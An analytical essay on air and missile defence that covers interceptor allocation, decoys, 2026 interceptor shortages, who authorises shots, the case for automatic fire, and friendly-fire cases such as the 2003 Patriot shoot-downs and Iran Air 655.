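The order in which the operator handles targets also matters. If the radar detects each drone 10 km away and the drone flies at 50 metres per second, the defence has 200 seconds before it arrives. An operator who always takes the oldest target first falls further behind with each one. Approval to fire on the fourteenth drone comes after 202 seconds, when it has already hit, and every later approval also comes too late. To avoid this, the software has to drop targets the defence can no longer stop and direct the operator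 to those it still can.

There are several ways to increase the number of approvals. The times here are illustrative:

| Arrangement | Work during the attack | Time for 100 drones |
|---|---|---|
| One operator approves each shot | 100 checks of 20 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Four operators approve each shot | 25 checks each | 8 minutes |
| One operator approves groups of ten | 10 checks of 40 seconds | 7 minutes |
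| Automatic fire within limits | One operator checks 15 exceptions | 5 minutes |

Adding operators lets people keep checking each target individually. This requires enough consoles and trained staff, and a way to prevent operators from accidentally approving two shots at the same drone. The number of operators needed also grows with the size of the attack, reaching 17 for 500 drones in ten minutes. But if all 100 drones appear at once, four operators can approve shots at only 40 in the 200 seconds available.

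Group approval suits drones that fly together and look alike, but it gives the operator only four seconds per track, and one mistake releases ten shots. If 1% of the tracks are really friendly or civilian aircraft, a random group of ten has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. The software can reduce this risk by removing any track with an unusual speed, height or route from the group, so that the operator looks at it separately.

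When a system fires automatically within set limits, people make most of the decisions beforehand. They might allow it to fire for the next 30 minutes at objects below 1,000 metres and slower than 250 km per hour that approach from one direction, using no more than 60 interceptors. A rescue helicopter could meet these conditions. Such limits are therefore much safer in closed airspace than near a working airport, where extra operators are probably worth the expense. The cap on interceptors at least keeps a fault from using up the whole stock.

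Faster approval helps only if the weapons can keep up. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) points out that a laser has to hold its beam on a drone for several seconds and cannot switch targets in the meantime. If each drone takes ten seconds, including the time to aim, one laser can engage at most 60 in ten minutes, however many shots the crew has approved.

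### Decoys

Decoys use up interceptors as well as operators' time. Russia sends cheap drones such as the Gerbera into Ukraine among its armed Shaheds, partly for this purpose. Suppose 50 armed drones and 50 decoys attack a defence with 60 interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying its target. If the defence cannot tell decoys from armed drones, it fires at 60 of the 100 at random. On average it destroys 21 armed drones, and 29 get through.

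If the defence could recognise every decoy, it would fire one interceptor at each armed drone and a second at ten of them, and only about 13 armed drones would get through. With a classifier that is right 90% of the time for both armed drones and decoys, about 17 would get through, including five that the defence deliberately let pass because the software had labelled them decoys. Imperfect recognition is still far better than none in this example, but it adds a kind of error that does not occur when the defence treats every drone as armed.

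The assignment formula can account for this uncertainty. A drone that would do 10 points of damage if real, but has a 50% chance of being a decoy, has a V of 5. The software ranks it below a confirmed threat with a V of 6 but still includes it in the assignment.

Attackers can also mix weapons that need very different defences. In July 2026 a ballistic missile killed American troops in Jordan after Iran fired missiles and drones together, according to a senior US official cited in *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026). The account does not establish whether the drones distracted the crew or used up interceptors, so the missile might have got through even without them.

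### Cost and stock

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, used interceptors much faster than factories could replace them. Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026) summarises CSIS estimates for the first 39 days. The United States used an estimated 130 to 250 of its 410 SM-3s, ship-launched interceptors that cost $28.7 million each. It also used an estimated 1,060 to 1,430 of its 2,330 PAC-3 MSEs, the newest Patriot missile, which cost $3.9 million each. New PAC-3 MSEs take about three and a half years to deliver, according to the article.

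Stars and Stripes (2026) reported CSIS estimates that 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors, about a third of the prewar stock, and 234 to 278 of the 452 THAAD interceptors were left by late July. US forces had fired 27 to 37 Patriots a day in the first 39 days of the war. At that rate, the remaining Patriots would last three to four weeks.

Whether the interceptor shortage is a crisis depends on which war the stock is meant for. When about half the Patriots were gone, CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* judged that enough remained for any plausible course of the war with Iran. But an American defence official and a NATO official described the lack of advanced US interceptors in Europe as "beyond critical", according to PBS News' *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war* (2026). General Randy George, then the US Army's chief of staff, had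 warned before the war that the shortage would last into 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*.

Park writes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that, with stocks low, US forces may have to "take more risks with interceptions" because they have no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles. One such risk is firing one interceptor at each missile instead of two. If each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of a kill, firing two at each of 400 missiles would use 800 interceptors, roughly the whole remaining Patriot stock, and let 36 missiles through. Firing one at each would save 400 interceptors but let 120 missiles through.

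Commentators often compare the price of an interceptor with the price of its target. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that warships in the Red Sea fired interceptors costing a hundred times as much as the Houthi drones they destroyed, and so "lost the exchange while winning every engagement". The comparison helps in judging which side can keep fighting longer, but it is a poor guide to whether to take a single shot, because a $4 million interceptor is worth firing if it stops a cheap drone from hitting a billion-dollar ship.

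For a single shot, the interceptor's next-best use matters more. Suppose a battery has one interceptor left, with a 0.7 chance of a kill, and a drone is about to do 4 points of damage. Firing prevents 2.8 points of damage on average. But a ballistic missile that would do 50 points may arrive before the next delivery of interceptors. If the chance of that is above 8%, keeping the interceptor prevents more damage on average. No sensor can measure that chance, so somebody has to estimate it, and whether the battery fires at the drone can depend on the estimate.

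Ukraine's experience shows why cheap weapons matter. In October 2026 it reported intercepting more than 8,000 targets, mostly drones. Firing one PAC-3 MSE at each would have cost about $31 billion and used more than three times the American prewar stock. Cheaper weapons save Patriot interceptors for ballistic missiles, but Ukraine has still run short of Patriot interceptors. Early in the Iran war, CSIS had warned that the fighting would divert munitions Ukraine needed (Park, in *Iran War Cost Estimate Update*).

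### Who is left undefended

When there are more threats than interceptors, the values Vⱼ determine which places get no protection. In the example with three interceptors, the second threat gets one if its value is above 0.9. Below that, a third interceptor on the first threat saves more, and the second threat arrives unopposed. If the first threat is heading for an airfield valued at 10 and the second for a village, a person who sets the village's value at 0.8 instead of 1 leaves it undefended.

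Even if an operator must approve every shot, a village may still go undefended, because the operator reviews only the shots the software proposes. To protect the village, the operator would have to notice the omission, take an interceptor away from another place and accept the greater risk there, all within the time available. People usually decide which places to favour beforehand, when they list the places to be defended and give each one a value.

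Commanders have to weigh a power station against a block of flats, or the radar that protects a whole city against the people living next to it, and these choices are hard to express as numerical values. Norkin's method lets them guarantee every place a minimum chance of protection, but they cannot meet that guarantee everywhere when they have fewer interceptors than threats. The values also have to stay secret, because an attacker who knew them could aim at the places the defence had decided to give up.

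People can still change the values assigned to defended sites during an attack. If the aircraft have left an airfield or a hospital has taken in evacuees, an officer can correct that site's value in 20 seconds, the time it would take to approve a single shot, and the correction can redirect all the interceptors not yet fired. A mistake in the new value would affect all of those interceptors too.

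## Who authorises the shot, and the case for letting the machine fire

After software assigns an interceptor to a target, somebody with the authority to fire has to order the launch, or the system has to launch under that person's authority. US forces call this permission "engagement authority". It starts with the joint force commander, who runs the whole campaign and delegates it to subordinates. According to *FM 3-01* (2020), the US Army's field manual on air defence, even the leader of a small team with a short-range missile launcher may receive it when an air battle intensifies.

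### How commanders delegate the decision

An area air defence commander sets the rules of engagement for the whole theatre and usually controls when a battery may shoot, though a different officer commands the battery's soldiers. A battery commander can therefore have orders to protect an airfield and still lack permission to fire at an aircraft heading for it. The Army accepts this split because its missiles fly through airspace that it shares with the other services.

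Before any target appears, the area commander's plans and orders settle much of what a battery may do. They set the weapons control status (free, tight or hold), mark routes for friendly aircraft, and open and close the zones in which missile units may engage. They also specify who may identify a track and who may order fire at it, and these can be different people. How much of this authority commanders delegate depends on air traffic, the phase of the war and political sensitivities. Self-defence is a standing exception. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, all weapon control procedures include the right to it, though that right may not extend to defending others.

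Automatic fire delegates the decision to shoot further, from a person to a set of conditions. The last human decision before a shot may then be the order to switch the mode on, so it matters who can give that order, for which targets and for how long. On a warship, the captain normally makes this decision but can delegate it to the officer running the operations room. The table compares four kinds of weapon in general terms.

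| Weapon | What people set beforehand | What a person does when a target appears | Time for that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Which directions, speeds and courses count as a threat | Watches, and can order the gun to hold fire | A few seconds |
| Iron Dome | Which places to protect | Usually approves launches that the software recommends | Often under a minute |
| Aegis | Rules that combine speed, height, course and IFF reply | Approves each launch, or watches and can stop it | Seconds to minutes |
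| Interceptor drone | The area to patrol and the kinds of target | Usually steers by camera and can break off | Often minutes |

Aegis is the combat system on many American and allied warships. The ship's crew writes the rules and chooses whether the system recommends a launch or launches by itself when a track matches them, so two identical ships can respond differently to the same track. An interceptor drone is a small aircraft that rams another drone or explodes beside it. On some models, software steers the last stretch once the pilot has picked the target. The pilot has usually seen the target itself by then, whereas the crew of a missile battery may have seen only a symbol on a screen.

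An outsider can learn from descriptions like these that a weapon has an automatic mode, but not how often captains use it. Armed forces generally keep the exact settings secret, because an attacker who knew a rule's speed threshold could fly just below it.

### The argument and its premises

The case for automatic fire rests on five premises: some attacks leave too little time for a person to approve the shot, people die when a shot comes late, the targets are mostly uncrewed, the software is at least as accurate as a person in those conditions, and a person adds delay but no information.

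A simple comparison of deaths shows how the premises fit together. Automatic fire is the better choice if

p × d × L > (1 − p) × c × W

Here p is the chance that a track the software would fire on is a real attacker, d is how much waiting for approval lowers the chance of stopping the attacker, and L is the number of deaths if it gets through. The share of wrong shots that a person would prevent is c, and W is the number of deaths from each wrong shot.

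Suppose a missile that hits a ship kills 20 people on average, and waiting for a person's approval lowers the chance of stopping it by 30 percentage points. Requiring approval then leads to an average of six more deaths for each real missile. Suppose also that the person would prevent half of the wrong shots. In waters closed to civil traffic, a wrong shot might kill a crew of two, so approval saves an average of one life for each friendly aircraft the software would fire at. Automatic fire is better there if the chance that a target is a real missile is above 14%. Under an airway, where a wrong shot might kill 150 people, that chance has to be above 93%. Automatic fire could therefore be justified in one place and not in the other, even for the same ship with the same software.

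Some attacks leave too little time for a person to approve each shot, such as a low-flying Mach 3 missile or 100 drones that face a single operator. But a radar aircraft would leave time for approval against the missile, as would three more operators against the drones, so a military that buys neither is partly responsible for its shortage of time. Supporters of automation can fairly answer that the radar aircraft may be elsewhere on the day, or that 500 drones may come instead of 100. That is a good reason to have an automatic mode ready, but a weaker reason to leave it on. However, a crew that waits for the missile to appear before switching modes uses up the seconds it needed to approve the shot, so somebody has to switch beforehand, in response to a warning.

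The number of people killed because a shot comes late depends on what the attacker is about to hit and whether people there have taken cover. *JP 3-01*, the US armed forces' joint doctrine for countering air and missile threats, calls for warnings, hardened shelters and dispersal at every location, including those with active defences, because a concentrated attack may overwhelm any defence. Shelter lowers L without a shot, which weakens the case for firing before anyone has checked the target. But a radar or a power station can't take shelter, and people need time to reach a bunker.

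Missiles, rockets and drones carry no crew, so a correct shot at one usually kills nobody. The deaths come from incorrect shots, when the software has mislabelled the object. The lack of a crew is therefore the strongest argument for automatic fire where no crewed aircraft resembles the target. A rule that lets the machine fire only at objects travelling at 2 km per second is fairly safe in this respect if the track is right, but a rule for drones is not, because a large drone can fly at the speed and height of a light aircraft or a helicopter. Interceptors and their debris also fall to the ground, and *JP 3-01* tells planners to take account of that.

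The claim about accuracy mixes two kinds of error. Suppose the software misses 1% of attackers and labels 1% of friendly aircraft hostile, while a hurried crew misses 10% of attackers but labels only 0.5% of friendly aircraft hostile.

| | 10 attackers among 1,000 friendly aircraft | 100 attackers among 10 friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Misses 0.1 attackers, labels 10 friendly aircraft hostile | Misses 1 attacker, labels 0.1 friendly aircraft hostile |
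| Crew | Misses 1 attacker, labels 5 friendly aircraft hostile | Misses 10 attackers, labels 0.05 friendly aircraft hostile |

With the same error rates, the software does far better in a mass attack, while the crew makes half as many dangerous mistakes in a crowded sky. So calling the software "at least as accurate" as the crew means little without stating the mix of traffic. A fair test would also give the crew only the few seconds it would really have, since a person who does well with two minutes may do badly with seven seconds. The test should include conditions unfamiliar to the software, because its accuracy on recorded data can fall sharply in the field.

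Most of the disagreement is about the last premise, which amounts to setting c at zero. If a person never prevents a wrong shot, delay only does harm and automatic fire is always better. That premise is close to true for an operator who sees only the software's track and label and has no time to ask anyone about them, but it is false for one who can look through a camera, call air traffic control or remember that a damaged aircraft is on its way home. Engineers can give the software some of this knowledge in advance, such as flight plans and landing times, but they can't include what nobody foresaw. Experiments can test how often supervisors catch such errors.

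The argument for letting the machine fire is strongest against fast missiles in closed airspace, where there is little time to decide and there are few innocent aircraft that could be mistaken for a missile. At least three of its premises are in doubt when the targets are slow drones near an airport.

### Langley

The official findings on two American cases do not describe a person who was too slow to approve a shot, although supporters of faster decisions often cite both as examples of the harm done by hesitation.

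In December 2023 drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights, as Gopalaswamy and Dant recount. The base detected them but did not stop them. In The War Zone's *Here’s What NORAD’s Commander Just Told Us*, an Air Force general describes one as about 20 feet (six metres) long and flying at more than 100 miles per hour. A base spokesperson said in The War Zone's *Mysterious Drones Swarmed Langley AFB For Weeks* that none of the incursions "appeared to exhibit hostile intent".

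That judgement had legal consequences. Every US base may defend itself against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, but it needs "covered" status under a law known as section 130i to act against a drone before that point. The law ties this status to nine kinds of mission, such as nuclear deterrence and missile defence. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that only a handful of sites had it. Luke Air Force Base in Arizona, which trains about three quarters of F-35 pilots, did not have covered status.

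Nobody higher up could easily step in. General Gregory Guillot, who took over NORAD and the US Northern Command two months later, found that NORAD's responsibility for drones was limited to an attack "of national consequence". Northern Command had no authority to act, because each service guards its own bases. Guillot's predecessor, General Glen VanHerck, told The War Zone that he had lacked both the authority and the means to detect and defeat such drones. The War Zone's *OK To Shoot Down Cartel Drones Flying Over Border* reports that the local congressman, Rob Wittman, said base officials had received no authority to respond. In Defense One's *Pentagon warns it’s not prepared for homeland drone attack* (2025), a senior defence official blamed part of the wider problem on a "relatively untested" process for coordinating with other agencies.

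The confusion continued after the drones had gone. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) reports that more than 20 policy documents dealt with counter-drone equipment in the United States, most of them secret and some in conflict with each other. Officials had to buy and test the equipment before they could ask for permission to use it, and a large percentage of installations did not have that permission. Even covered status would not have been enough for the Navy's shipbuilding office in Newport News, Virginia, because its guards were contractors, who could not legally operate the equipment.

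An automatic weapon at Langley would have needed the same permission to fire as a person, and faster software would not have supplied evidence of hostile intent. A change in the rules could help. According to DefenseScoop, guidance that the defence secretary signed on 8 December 2025 widened the area that base commanders may defend and named unauthorised drone surveillance as a threat. Bases can apply this guidance with or without automatic fire.

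### Tower 22 and Port Shuaiba

In the second case, on 28 January 2024, an attack drone struck Tower 22, a small US outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the Army's investigation and reconstructed the night from it. Shortly after 4 a.m. the outpost received a report that militias were discussing a drone attack on social media. At 5:30 the watch team was following an American drone as it came in to land. A minute later the radar system showed an unknown object approaching from the south. Nobody assessed it as a threat or sounded the alarm, and the explosion came at 5:35.

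An operator in the earlier drone example took 20 seconds to approve a shot, so four minutes was enough time for a person to decide. But Tower 22 had no weapon that could shoot a drone down, only electronic systems for disabling or diverting them. Four months earlier, the Army's headquarters for the Middle East had denied the outpost an air defence system because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. The headquarters had also refused a better radar. Gopalaswamy and Dant count Tower 22 among failures to tell friend from enemy and note that no interceptor launched, but don't mention that the outpost had none.

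The investigators still put much of the blame on people. Crew members said they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or considered too distant to matter. An enlisted soldier was in charge instead of an officer, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". Long shifts had tired them out, and their drills were inadequate. The Army's first assessment had been less critical of the crew. Horton, Nakashima and Oakford reported in *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* that the drone may have escaped detection because it flew low.

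An automatic siren linked to the radar might have saved lives at Tower 22 by giving people up to four minutes to reach the bunkers. But the siren would have had to ignore the American drone, and the radar could not tell drones from other objects. If every bird had set off the siren, soldiers would soon have ignored it. Automatic jamming is harder to judge, because it might have disrupted the friendly drone as well.

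In March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (Brook, Bynum and colleagues, 2026) reported that, according to the Army's review, neither radar nor any other defence detected the drone and no alarm sounded. Some soldiers accused the Army of doing too little to protect them. Permission to fire automatically would have made no difference against a drone that nobody had detected. The attack is therefore poor evidence that waiting for approval kills people, though it doesn't prove that waiting never does.

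### Golden Dome's adjustable automation

The argument about time is much stronger for the planned American missile shield. On 14 September 2026 its director, General Guetlein, described an adjustable arrangement in which control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can shift by degrees to greater automation when attacks become faster.

Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and accept that no human chain of command could handle thousands of tracks in the time a hypersonic attack allows. They object that Guetlein described a slider without deciding who moves it. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which targets the system then engages by itself and which it refuses, and what happens if space debris looks like a launch or an enemy has learned what moves the slider. In their view, these are questions of authority as much as engineering, and nuclear forces have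 answered similar ones through doctrine and law.

Officials have said little about who would authorise a shot. *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein* (2026), written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, covers the threat, the estimated cost of about $185 billion and the companies involved, but not authorisation. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reports that officials at a closed industry briefing in August 2025 showed slides about an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept" without explaining what it would mean in practice.

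The slider also has a timing problem. A space-based interceptor has to hit a rising missile within about three minutes of launch. If a surprise attack begins while the system is in its peacetime setting, somebody has to recognise the attack and change the setting within that time too. That one decision can still replace hundreds of approvals for individual shots. If changing the setting takes 30 seconds and approving a shot takes ten, the change starts to save time with the fourth missile. But the system still has to wait for a person before it can fire at the first few missiles. Officials could avoid that delay by changing the setting early in every crisis, but a crisis can last for weeks, and ordinary space launches and missile tests may continue throughout.

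Keeping a person in the loop in peacetime may be less of a disadvantage than it seems. Wright argues that even a fully automatic system would benefit from 30 more seconds of observation, although the wait requires heavier satellites.

Companies that hope to build the system tend to favour having people supervise it rather than approve each shot. Dan Wald, director of artificial intelligence at Booz Allen Hamilton, wants to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and says this need not end their oversight. Under his plan, software would recommend interceptions and the number of people needed would fall from a dozen to "two men in a can". Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations in ten minutes and one person checks each. Twelve people would have 72 seconds for each recommendation, and two would have 12. The two would still formally have oversight, but a promise of human control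 is hard to assess without knowing how many targets each person has to watch. Some engineers would go further and allow a fully automatic mode for certain attacks, after thorough testing.

### Rules written and rehearsed beforehand

Gopalaswamy and Dant propose a middle course in which people write the rules for automatic action in advance and practise with them. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, the military body that warns civilians of attacks. A radar detection can trigger a warning within seconds, without anyone approving it, because officials wrote the rules beforehand and tested them against thousands of real launches. The comparison is only partly apt, because a false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while a false shot can bring down an aircraft.

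Air defence already uses rules of this kind. Under *JP 3-01*, planners decide in advance how many interceptors to fire at each missile, and how that number changes once the stock falls below a set level. They test the plan in war games and keep revising it during the campaign. A stock of interceptors is easy to count, however, and "the threat has accelerated" is not. A workable rule needs a trigger that people can check, a named person who may act on it, limits on the targets and a time at which the permission ends. For a hypothetical base that fears drones, the rules might look like this:

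| Setting | Trigger | Who may order it | What acts automatically | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | Nobody needs to | Sirens only | It is the default |
| Alert | A specific warning of attack | Base commander | Sirens, and jammers outside the friendly landing route | After 12 hours |
| Attack | Two sensors confirm at least five attackers | Officer on watch | Also guns, at drones below 1,000 metres in closed airspace | After 30 minutes |

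Such a table would have cleared up some of the crew's confusion at Tower 22, though it would not have given them a gun or a better radar. The warning at 4 a.m. would have allowed the "alert" setting, and the soldier on watch would not have needed the confidence to sound the alarm.

An enemy who guesses the rule can exploit it by sending only four drones, to stay below the threshold for the guns, or by sending five cheap decoys to cross it, perhaps just as a rescue helicopter is returning. Requiring the officer's order as well as the trigger offers some protection against the decoys, but adds a delay of a few seconds once per attack. The officer also needs permission to switch back early. Otherwise the guns stay on for the rest of the half hour, even after everyone has realised the mistake.

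Rehearsal can show whether the rules are safe, but it takes a lot of data. If a system has met n harmless aircraft under realistic conditions and would have fired at none of them, the highest error rate r still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, follows from

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

Even if a system assesses 3,000 harmless aircraft without an error, its true error rate could still be one in 1,000. At a base with 1,000 friendly flights a month, that rate would mean an average of one wrong shot a month if the guns were always on. To show that the rate is below one wrong shot in 100 years of such traffic, the system would have to assess 3.6 million friendly flights without an error, or 300 years of traffic at that base.

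Armed forces can collect such numbers without firing, by running the automatic rule alongside the crew at many bases and recording every shot it would have taken. Time limits also reduce the requirement, because a gun that is on automatic for only a few hours a year meets far fewer aircraft. Damaged aircraft, wrong IFF codes and jammed radars are a harder problem because they are rare in peacetime traffic. Planners have to stage them in exercises, where they can try hundreds of cases but not millions.

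## Mistaken shoot-downs by machines and by people

Combat has produced some of the failures that planners find hard to stage, such as broken IFF equipment, false tracks and a misaligned radar. These failures contributed to several mistaken shoot-downs that official investigators later examined. One of Patriot's two mistaken shoot-downs in 2003 followed an automatic launch that nobody intended. In other cases a person chose to fire, at least once while a ship's computers held the correct data.

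### A Tornado labelled as a missile

Late on 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. The second had just begun to descend when an American Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet (5.5 km), killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

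The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The software labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery. The Tornado did not reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. The rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and the crew had about one minute to decide.

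The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry board wanted criteria based on the known threat from Iraq. It also thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, because the battery was the apparent target.

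A reply to the encrypted IFF signal, Mode 4, would have prevented the shot. The battery's IFF equipment was working, but the Tornado's had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked it before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted signal, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion only through a neighbouring battery.

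*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) concludes that the battery relied on one source of identification, which failed. The crew had time to ask only one independent question, and the answer was misleading. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the existing rules and had not been negligent (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Another crew following the same rules might well have fired too.

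### An F/A-18 and a launch nobody intended

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before Patriot fired again. Hawley explains that batteries could stay in automatic mode but had to put their launchers on standby. The software could still choose a target, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. A person again had to approve a shot, but did so through the same step ordinarily used to prepare a launcher for firing.

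Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq when Patriot displays showed a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the track was false and came from electromagnetic interference, but it looked strongly confirmed. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation that relied partly on unnamed Army sources, reports that several batteries appeared to be tracking the missile. The software had calculated a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at one battery's position, and the battalion's command post showed the same missile.

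The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers brought to ready. The director only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Once the launchers left standby, nothing prevented a launch, and the first available one fired. Riggs's sources say that two missiles launched before the crew could open a display showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

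There was no ballistic missile to hit. The interceptor turned on its own radar seeker as it approached the predicted meeting point, detected the F/A-18 and killed White.

Hawley is unsure whether the director did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the evidence looked much clearer afterwards than it had at the time, and the crews had acted as the Army trained them to.

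Accounts differ on what the radars detected. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reports that Central Command's investigators blamed operators for mistaking the jet for an Iraqi missile, and Riggs's sources agree. In Hawley's account, the false track had nothing to do with the jet until the interceptor found the jet. Better classification might have saved White if the software misread a real aircraft, but if the apparent missile was only interference, the remedy would have been to recognise the track as false.

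People prevented a second loss that night, according to Riggs's sources. About 160 km to the south, another battery's display changed the symbol for White's lead aircraft from an unknown to a ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but it was further away and had more time, so its officers examined the flight data and held fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White's jet saw 15 ballistic missiles on its display at once. It had lost contact with its battalion and had permission to fire, but the crew no longer trusted the software and did not fire. The sources believe the tracks were friendly aircraft. If these accounts are right, people can prevent wrong shots when they have time to check or a recent reason to doubt the machine.

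The Army had such a reason before the war. According to an internal report quoted by Riggs, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks, but units in Kuwait never received the warning. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that operational tests had already shown the software misclassifying aircraft. Upgrades had not fully fixed the problem, and operators' training did not reflect the test results.

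After White's death, the Air Force no longer let the batteries fire, even in self-defence, without specific permission from an Air Force controller for each shot. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them killed anyone or caused damage. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the board considered the ninth a probable success. The missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, but their short range and the need to destroy possible chemical warheads at high altitude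 made them harder targets. Nine successes out of nine are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 72%.

Patriot's role in this war was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. A friendly aircraft was therefore in danger mainly if the software misclassified it as a missile, which official investigators found had happened in both cases.

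The board was puzzled that the IFF problems had never received enough money and determination to fix them, and it wanted safe return corridors as an additional protection. It also criticised the lack of a shared air picture and the batteries' largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software. The board thought this way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war there were only nine engagements of enemy missiles, compared with some 41,000 friendly sorties. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

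The board was cautious about assigning causes because each incident involved a complicated chain of failures, and there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

### Why an accurate classifier can give mostly false alarms

A ratio of 4,000 to one can make even an accurate classifier unreliable. Suppose software labels 99% of enemy missiles hostile and mislabels only one friendly aircraft in 1,000. For each enemy missile there are 4,000 friendly flights, so on average the software gives 0.99 correct alarms and four false ones:

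share of alarms that are right = 0.99 / (0.99 + 4,000 × 0.001) = 0.99 / 4.99 ≈ 20%

Only about one alarm in five is right. If there are equal numbers of friends and enemies, the same software gives 0.99 correct alarms for every 0.001 false ones:

share of alarms that are right = 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.001) ≈ 99.9%

A crew may therefore have good reason to trust an alarm during a simulated mass attack in training, but very little reason to trust the same alarm over Iraq. At 4,000 to one, the software could mislabel only one friendly aircraft in about 400,000 if 99% of its alarms were to be right.

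If a person checks each alarm a second time and rejects 90% of the false ones and 2% of the real ones, the share of the remaining alarms that are real rises from 20% to 71%. This assumes that the person has information the software lacks.

The real result was better than the example: nine of the 11 American Patriot engagements, or 82%, were against enemy missiles. One reason may be that many friendly flights never came near a battery. If only a tenth of them did, the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles would fall to 400 to one, and 71% of the software's alarms would be right even without a second check. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot crews did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. Including those missiles would by itself lower the ratio to about 2,700 to one, and 27% of alarms would be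 right.

Other omissions make the example too optimistic. Batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so there were many more than 41,000 chances to make a mistake. The errors were also not independent, because an aircraft with a dead IFF system answers none of the batteries it passes, and interference can produce the same false track repeatedly. The calculation also has no category for a false track that corresponds to no aircraft, because it is neither a friend nor an enemy.

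A single error rate also doesn't show where the errors occur. Software can usually tell a ballistic missile from a jet in level flight, but mistakes are much more likely when an aircraft descends steeply towards a radar or several radars interfere with one another. The rate also changes from hour to hour, because a confirmed missile launch makes the next alarm more believable. Even when the software mislabels an aircraft, rules, launcher settings and people can still prevent a shot.

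### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship's captain, Will Rogers, had two missiles fired at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, had correct information about the airliner. A US Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty found from the ship's recordings that the airliner had climbed steadily within its airway while sending a civilian transponder code. Crew members had nevertheless told the captain that it was descending and speeding up, and one had reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. Investigators thought this operator had probably left the IFF equipment set to the area around the airport and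 so picked up a reply from another aircraft.

They attributed the false reports of a descent to stress and to crew members unconsciously fitting the data to the attack they expected. A later explanation involves track numbers. The *Vincennes* and a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had given the airliner different numbers. When the network merged the two tracks, it kept the frigate's number and later gave the *Vincennes*'s number to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen that aircraft's data instead of the airliner's. This could explain the false reports, but nobody has proved it.

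The crew had other chances to notice the mistake. A sailor checked an airline timetable but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. The ship's large screens did not display altitude, so officers had to rely on colleagues reading numbers from smaller ones. The airliner could not receive radio warnings on the military distress frequency, and its pilots may not have realised that the warnings on the civilian frequency were for them. The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The captain of the *Sides*, following the same aircraft, judged that it was no threat.

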